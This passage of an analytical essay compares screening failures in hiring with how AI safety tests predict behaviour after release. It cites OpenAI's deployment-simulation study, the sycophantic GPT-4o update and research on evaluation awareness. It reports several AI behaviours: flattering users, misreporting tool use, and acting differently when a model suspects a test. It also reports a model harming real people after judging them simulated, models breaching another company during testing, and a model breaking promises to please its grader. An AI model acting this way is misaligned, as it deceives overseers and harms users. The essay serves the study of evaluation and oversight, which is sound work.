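| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 29% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 29% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 37% |
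| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 45% |

The estimates changed mainly because earlier analysts had made a mistake in correcting for range restriction, though newer data also changed some of them. Researchers can measure how much selection narrowed the spread of scores only if they tested applicants. About 80% of the studies instead tested people who already had the job, and their employers had almost certainly chosen them by some other method. The earlier analysts took the correction from the applicant studies and applied it to every study.

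The correction for the narrower spread of test scores among those hired depends heavily on how the employer chose them. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test, the spread is 60% of the original, and the correction raises the validity by two thirds. If the employer used a different method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the spread usually stays at 90% or more, so the correction should raise the validity by about 10% at most. One earlier analysis put the validity of structured interviews at 0.70 after assuming that, in the studies of existing employees, employers had hired only the top 5% of applicants. Without that assumption, Sackett and colleagues get 0.45 from the same data. They made no correction where they lacked the information for one, so some of their figures may be a little low.

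Validity also varies a lot around these averages. In roughly a tenth of settings, the validity of structured interviews would be below 0.18. The estimate for cognitive ability tests has since fallen again, to 0.23, which would raise the share of below-average hires in the table to 34%. The revision lowers validity less for employers who combine methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that average validity across all combinations of five common methods, used singly or together, falls only from 0.51 to 0.47.

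The 80% figure also matters because existing employees who take a test for research have little to gain from a high score, whereas applicants could gain a job. If a test is easy to fake, its validity measured on employees may therefore overstate its validity for applicants.

### Faked personality tests

Advice on beating personality tests dates back to at least 1956, when William Whyte's critique of corporate life, *The Organization Man*, included an appendix called "How to Cheat on Personality Tests". The right answers on these tests are usually obvious ("I am a productive person"), and an employer can't check them.

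Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, compared 197 job applicants at a property management company at a Colorado ski resort with 73 current employees. The jobs included housekeeping, laundry and the front desk. Everyone took the same personality questionnaire, which included a scale meant to detect deliberate faking. The employees knew that management would not see their individual answers. Applicants scored an average of 1.09 standard deviations higher than employees on the faking scale.

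Applicants exaggerated by different amounts, so exaggeration could change their ranking. Rosse and colleagues ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, the trait that most consistently predicts job performance. They called a faking score extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the employees' average. Extreme scores were found in 13% of all the ranked applicants, 44% of the top 32, and seven of the top eight. When each applicant's faking score was subtracted from their conscientiousness score, the number of applicants with extreme faking scores in the top eight fell to four.

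So strict selection favoured the applicants who inflated their answers most, much as a high threshold favours candidates with extreme errors in the heavy-tailed model. But the hiring decision was simulated, and nobody measured how well the applicants later worked. The faking scale may also measure some real self-control, since even among the employees, people with high faking scores described themselves as much less impulsive (the correlation was −0.54). Rosse and colleagues cite an analysis by Ones and others in which scores on similar scales had almost no correlation with job performance. If so, people who fake are about average workers, and an employer who fills its top places with them does about as well as it would by hiring at random.

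Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton (2003), in *Faking and Selection*, measured later performance, but only on a laboratory task. They gave some volunteers an incentive to score well on a personality measure and asked others to answer honestly. Scores predicted performance less well in the group with the incentive, especially among the highest scorers. This comes closer to showing worse late outcomes, but a short task can't show how someone would do after months in a job.

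Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, compare honest and motivated test-takers more broadly. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) found that tests kept 64% to 72% of their validity when people had a reason to fake, based on 80 pairs of matched samples. In 55 of the pairs, researchers had told people to fake, but validity also fell in the 25 with real applicants, including when performance was measured by managers' ratings. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found a larger loss in matched samples, where validity fell from 0.27 when little was at stake to 0.12 when a job was. In unmatched studies, where the tests and jobs could also differ, it fell only from 0.17 to 0.13.

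Neither analysis counted bad hires, but the normal model gives a rough estimate of how the lost validity would affect their number. Suppose an employer hires the applicants who score in the top tenth on a personality test.

| | Validity | Below-average hires | Below-average hires per better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Test, high stakes | 0.12 | 42% | 0.7 |
| Test, low stakes | 0.27 | 31% | 0.5 |

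On Loy's matched figures, faking removes more than half of the test's benefit to the employer, who still makes fewer bad hires than with no test. This is an incomplete case of the weak form of Goodhart's law. The 42% could be too low for very selective employers, because a validity averaged over everyone is a poor guide to the top few, where the ski resort's most extreme scores were.

Both meta-analyses found that personality tests predicted performance less well when people had a reason to fake. This is evidence against the idea that faking is generally a sign of useful social skill. Some psychologists think it can be, because a person who can work out what an employer wants to hear will probably use the same skill at work. Tett and Simonet (2021) describe and reject this argument in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*. It's a reasonable hypothesis for some jobs, such as theme park work,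 where employees have to look cheerful all day.

### Retests and coaching

Tett and Simonet describe a 2007 study by Hogan and others in which rejected applicants took the same personality test again six months later. Their scores barely rose, though they should have jumped if applicants learn from failure how to beat a test. Hogan and others concluded that people present themselves favourably all the time, on tests and at work, so faking doesn't matter.

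The result is good evidence that these applicants did not learn to fake much better from being rejected. But they wanted a job both times and could have exaggerated just as much the first time, so it is poor evidence that faking is harmless. Comparing two sets of scores also can't show how well anyone would have done the job.

Sackett and colleagues point out that people can improve on job knowledge tests and work samples through study more readily than they can change their personality or cognitive ability. Someone who studies for an electrical safety test, for example, may learn electrical safety, so coaching for the test could raise both scores and later performance. Coaching on which personality answers to tick can raise only the score. This is a plausible inference from the content of the tests, but checking it would require comparing the later job performance of coached and uncoached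 hires.

### Applications written with AI

Writing a tailored cover letter used to take time, so the letter was a rough sign that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared about the job. AI models removed most of that effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers send a written proposal with a price. Galdin says employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*).

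The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, all with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added its own tool for writing proposals. To measure how well a proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. Criteria about the specific job counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero on those criteria. The average score rose from 5.2 out of 18 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the last months of the data. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9.

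Next they estimated what employers would pay for a better proposal. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In the last months of the data, the same improvement was worth $14.85. Employers had good reason to value proposals less. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, those whose proposals were one standard deviation better were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but this relationship disappeared afterwards. The time spent on a proposal still predicted a good result, but employers can't see that time, and among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer tended to score lower.

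These observed results show that an early screen lost its predictive validity once everyone could do well on it with little effort. Outcomes after the screen barely changed, with the job completion rate in the later period 0.99 times the rate in the earlier one. (Galdin and Silbert agreed not to publish the rates themselves.) The share of posted jobs that led to a hire was 0.97 times its earlier level, so if the completion rate also counts all posted jobs, completions per hire rose slightly.

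The platform's completion rate stayed stable, so it provides no evidence that AI-written applications caused more failed jobs. But this doesn't prove that the lost information was harmless. AI tools can also help people write code, so weaker workers may have become able to finish jobs they would once have failed, and a completed job can still be done poorly.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%, because workers have to compete on price and abler workers tend to charge more. Workers end up 4% worse off, while employers end up less than 1% better off because the lower pay makes up for the weaker hires.

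These percentages need more caution than the observed ones. The model's estimates of ability come from workers' prices and the effort they put into proposals, not from how their jobs turned out. The simulation also removes the signal completely, while employers in the real market still placed some value on a good proposal. It matches the case in the earlier 100-candidate example where every candidate is disguised and the screen is no better than none. More weak workers get through, but the employers who hire them lose little. The losses fall mainly on workers, especially the able ones who miss out on jobs.

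Experiments elsewhere found smaller effects. According to Columbia Business School, Bo Cowgill and colleagues found that AI assistance made evaluators 4% to 9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but those applicants did not get more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. A screen can therefore remain partly useful if the people using it know which parts have become easy to fake, although neither study followed anyone into a job.

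### Promoting the best salespeople

A screen can also pick the wrong people even when nobody games it. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) used sales records from many companies to study who became a sales manager and how well their teams then did. The Peter principle is the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they do badly. The best salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but among those promoted, the better sellers tended to make worse managers.

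The high sales were real, but the companies were selecting on skill in the old job when they needed skill in the new one. The result doesn't mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager. A mediocre seller who gets promoted presumably has other strengths, such as working well with colleagues. The companies seem to have required less of these strengths from star sellers, who may get promoted without them.

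If a company promotes even more strictly on sales, it will probably get more weak managers, and preventing gaming would not help. To get better managers, it would have to give more weight to signs of management ability. It might still choose not to, because the prospect of promotion encourages everyone to sell, and the extra sales could outweigh the harm from some bad managers. Counting only failures in the new job would miss that benefit.

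### Better screens and the people who stay

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Workers hired with the test stayed longer than those hired without it. Managers could overrule the test, and those who did so more often made hires who left sooner. Applicants had an incentive to give the answers they thought the company wanted, but the test still improved a late outcome. Staying longer doesn't mean working well, but an early departure is itself an expensive failure where turnover is high.

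Changing how an employer conducts interviews can also help. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomized experiment comparing interviews by human recruiters with interviews by an AI voice agent. The experiment covered 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, with an initial screen before the interview (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible and entered the experiment. Some applicants got a human interviewer, some got the AI, and some could choose. In every group, human recruiters made the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardized test.

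The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These increases are all relative to the number of applicants. Because the numbers starting and staying rose by nearly the same proportion, a new employee's chance of staying a month was about the same as before.

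Suppose 100 people start after human interviews and 70 of them stay. After AI interviews, 118 would start and about 82 would stay. Early departures would rise from 30 to about 36, but the share of hires who leave early would stay at about 30%. The employer would keep about 12 more employees from the same applicants, and the additional hires would be about as likely to stay as the others. If the employer had made more offers simply by lowering its standards, the additional hires would probably have left early more often.

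Other measures are consistent with this. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* reports no significant difference in how many people the employer dismissed, and the later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), found no decline in the productivity of those hired. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to more consistent interviews that collected more relevant information. That explanation fits the large difference in validity between structured and unstructured interviews, though here the AI only conducted the interviews and people still judged the answers.

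The AI interviews also had drawbacks. Recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them, and about 7% had technical problems, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment involved a single provider, labour market and type of job. Applicants had also had little chance to learn which answers worked best with the AI interviewer. Employers on Freelancer.com valued tailored proposals only as long as these were hard to produce, so repeating the interview experiment after applicants have had a few years of coaching would better test whether the gains last.

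## Deployed AI systems: test results compared with behaviour after release

AI developers can measure late failures more precisely than employers, who judge the people they hire by noisy ratings that take months to collect. Developers can log real conversations and grade them the same way as test answers, then compare a released model's behaviour with its test results.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

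In a June 2026 study, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour for four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts with real ChatGPT conversations from a model already in use. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader labels any misbehaviour in these replies, and the rate of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies to measure the actual rate.

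The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The data cover about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding product Codex. The results therefore describe ordinary chat better than work by AI agents.

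The researchers compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already uses for launch decisions. The test consists of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so there were 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13, and the test for 7. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was correct on 20 and the test on 16.

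Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate changed a lot. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage for the simulation. Still, missing failures that become more common in real use is a serious weakness in a test.

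The simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI gives its median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can score highly on this measure without predicting what changes in a new model, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the observed rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gave 0.87.

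### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat an assumption of no change since GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The method is therefore most useful for rates that change a lot, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones will.

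The following rates for some of the 20 categories are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

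The first two forecasts would have been very useful before release. The other three got the direction of change wrong. One of these was for *calculator hacking*, which means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 had nearly stopped doing this, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues checked this by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but did not. They estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They had generated replies with a different system from the one that serves users, and have since fixed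 this.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the figures for the competing methods, which improved the results for both methods. Openly reporting all three stages makes the study more credible, but the corrected advantage over the difficult prompts in estimating rates (p = 0.047) is only suggestive, because the correction came after the outcomes were known.

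The simulation can find new problems as well as forecast known ones. When the researchers ran an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. The audit would have caught the problem before release if OpenAI had run it then. Calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, so finding it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

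### Does weak prediction show that training moved the failures?

OpenAI uses the difficult prompts to decide whether to launch a model, but they predicted real behaviour poorly. A test can predict poorly without anyone having optimized against it, so this result doesn't show that optimization moved failures into real use. Because these prompts are hard by design, they over-represent situations that few users create, and a model can change in those situations without changing much elsewhere.

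If training had taught the models only to pass the difficult prompts, most of the test's errors should be cases where test results improved but behaviour in use worsened. The figures published by Williams and colleagues do not show this. Excluding extremism, the test got the direction of change wrong in eight cases. In three, test results improved while behaviour in use worsened, and in five the opposite happened. Some of these changes are tiny, and eight cases are too few to rule anything out.

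One category does look like what the worry predicts.

| Hateful content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on difficult prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Failures in use, per 100,000 replies | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

At every step from one model to the next, the test correctly indicated whether failures in use would rise or fall. But between the first model and the last, failures on the test fell by half while failures in use more than tripled. That could happen if OpenAI's training improved replies to familiar prompts more than replies to others. For help with non-violent crime, failures on the difficult prompts fell from 11.4% to zero, and failures in use also fell, from 31.0 to 11.4 per 100,000. Someone who picked a single category could therefore use the same study to argue either that improvement on the test carries over to use or that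 it doesn't.

Other things also changed between these models, including what users asked and OpenAI's standing instructions to its models. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to the instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

To show that optimization moved the failures, researchers would have to compare behaviours that developers trained against with similar behaviours that they did not. Suppose, as an invented example, that two kinds of harmful advice each appear in 10% of test answers and 40 of every 100,000 real replies. Developers train against only the first kind, which falls to 1% of test answers and 30 of every 100,000 real replies. If the second kind also falls to 30 in real use, the training probably had no effect outside the test, and some other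 change caused the drop. If the second kind rises to 60, the training probably halved the real rate that the first kind would otherwise have reached. Researchers could not distinguish these cases by looking at the first kind alone, because its test result and real rate are the same in both.

The comparison is most convincing if developers choose at random which behaviours to train against. They also need to check that the training didn't affect the other behaviours, because training that removes a shared cause would improve both groups and appear to have no effect. OpenAI's study does not divide its categories into randomly chosen trained and untrained groups. The laboratory studies of safety training compare trained and untrained versions of a model, but their late stage is a simulated audit.

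### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, passed its tests but failed within days of release because it had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

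In OpenAI's review before launch, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour "generally looked good". In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the few testers' impressions and launched the update.

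The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI could restore the old version quickly and fairly simply because it still had it, but this could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

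OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users and penalized it for thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is the clearest case from a deployed AI system of optimization making behaviour after release worse. The updated model was worse than the version it replaced, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law. The A/B test, the last check before launch, counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the training had, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. It was a poor safeguard because a model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the test.

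Still, this is one episode, and OpenAI changed several things at once without publishing failure rates for the old and new versions. The optimization helps explain why the model became sycophantic, but OpenAI missed the problem partly because it had no test for sycophancy. A model that became sycophantic for an unrelated reason would have passed too.

In response, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided that personality or honesty problems could block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models and comment on them before launch. The testers' vague discomfort was more informative than the measurements, perhaps because nobody had trained the model to satisfy those testers.

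Serious harm can begin before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. A count of failures by stage would include this as an early failure, even though it affected another company, as a failure after release might. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, says that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, developers need safeguards around the tests themselves, and moving failures from release back into testing prevents less harm than it used to.

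### Models that recognize tests

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% from real conversations and 5.1% from simulated deployment. Most tests seemed to be identifiable from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

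Such suspicions appeared much less often when nobody asked about them. In a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals against the developers' wishes), GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being in a safety evaluation in 27% of cases, compared with 1.2% in tests for reward hacking and 0.018% in real conversations. The rate also varied among the scheming tests, from zero in several to 44% in one about sabotage.

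More recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the US level within months.

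Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits and counted the transcripts in which it treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The share was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's 2026 post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives that share as 29%. Percentages from these different measures don't form a trend.

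A model can also recognize an evaluation without saying so. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Counting only disclosures would have suggested that awareness was falling.

### Why awareness alone doesn't show worse behaviour

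A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would outside one. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution. To find out whether a model does this, researchers have to change what it believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

The results of such experiments differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal study of Anthropic's Claude Fable models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A test that included such a line would therefore understate Fable 5.2's cheating in that environment by a factor of about five. Even so, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the line. The study took a couple of days and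 reports this comparison for one environment.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes earlier experiments that found the same tendency. Removing a model's awareness that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, and the correct purpose and a wrong one moved results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. If a model misunderstands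 a test in this way, some of its failures there will never occur in use.

Believing that a situation is only a test can make a model behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

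Good test results are less informative when a model is aware of being tested. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 96% of them. If its behaviour doesn't depend on that suspicion, the 1,000 clean runs make a misbehaviour rate above 0.3% unlikely. If its behaviour does depend on it, only the other 40 runs are evidence about how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real, and they are consistent with a misbehaviour rate anywhere from zero to about 7%. Even those 40 runs may be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

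Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, which should make failures in use rarer, or from greater awareness of being evaluated, which may leave their frequency unchanged.

### Finding failures earlier

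Deployment simulation and staged release are both meant to expose a model to realistic conditions before everyone uses it. Simulation harms no users, because nobody receives the simulated replies. It also largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, at least for GPT-5.2, which could barely tell simulated conversations from real ones.

Simulation is harder for agents, which read files, run programs and contact other services. An unreleased model with access to real systems could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. With a basic imitation, the third model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model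 also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to forecast how often models would misbehave. The forecasts were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, presumably because chats that old contain little such work.

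Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by overall misbehaviour. Their ranking almost matched (rank correlation 0.97 across 11 models) one from Petri, which uses invented scenarios. This is mild evidence that results from artificial safety tests are still related to ordinary behaviour. But both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor refusals or invented facts, rather than rare and serious ones.

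Rare failures are the main limit of simulation. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A million simulated replies would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. A staged release can reveal rarer failures. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users tried a new model and sent ten messages each, they would send 50 million messages in a week, and that failure would occur about five times. But those failures would affect real people, and somebody would still have to notice them. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 100,000 would produce 500 false alarms over the same week.

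The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control of advanced AI should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization rather than on tests before release. OpenAI had tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users with encouraging results, but the problem became clear about three days after the rollout began and two days after it finished. Trying an update on a small group limits the number of people a failure can reach, as Google's canary releases do, but detecting the failure depends on what the developer measures and for how long. Emotional reliance might take months to appear, and few companies would hold back a release that long.

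Competition already limits the time for testing. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. Staged release eases the time pressure somewhat because testing can continue while a limited group uses the model. It does not address harm during training or internal testing, before any user has access.

### Would these methods survive as training targets?

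Williams and colleagues tested simulated deployment as a way to forecast behaviour, not as something to train against. But OpenAI has already used its results to decide what to fix. If developers change models until the simulated failure rate is low enough, the forecasts could become less accurate.

Simulated conversations should withstand this better than a fixed set of difficult prompts. They are a random sample of what users do, so a fix that works across many of them will probably work in similar conversations after release. A model also can't behave well only in simulation if it can't distinguish simulation from real use. Training could weaken that protection, however, because rewarding a model only in simulation could teach it to detect whatever small differences remain. The 49.5% result came from a model given written instructions, and one trained to spot simulated sessions might do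 better.

The grader is probably the weaker point, because the same AI grader scores replies before and after release. If training taught a model to invent facts in ways that the grader misses, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall. The forecast would then look accurate even though users encountered as many invented facts as before. Some of the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to obscure their intentions there.

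A model's behaviour can depend heavily on what it believes its grader rewards. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewarded, then made each copy choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise. The copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that it rewarded honesty, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟* (2026). A model like this might behave well where it expects the grader to check and badly elsewhere, even if the test conversations are perfectly realistic.

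Data from staged release can fail in the same way. Thumbs-up ratings are very realistic data, since they come from real users in real conversations. They still became misleading once OpenAI trained GPT-4o to get them, because they record whether people like an answer, not whether it is good for them. OpenAI later said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target, but it takes longer to measure, and a model could learn to raise it by encouraging dependence.

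Developers could protect both methods by holding out some conversations, some categories of misbehaviour and at least one independent grader, preferably with human reviewers checking a sample. They could then also estimate how much of the improvement was real. Suppose a fault appears in 40 of every 100,000 simulated replies, and developers change the model until the usual grader finds only 4. If the independent grader also found 40 before the change and finds 13 per 100,000 in real use afterwards, the change removed 27 faults rather than the apparent 36, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over.
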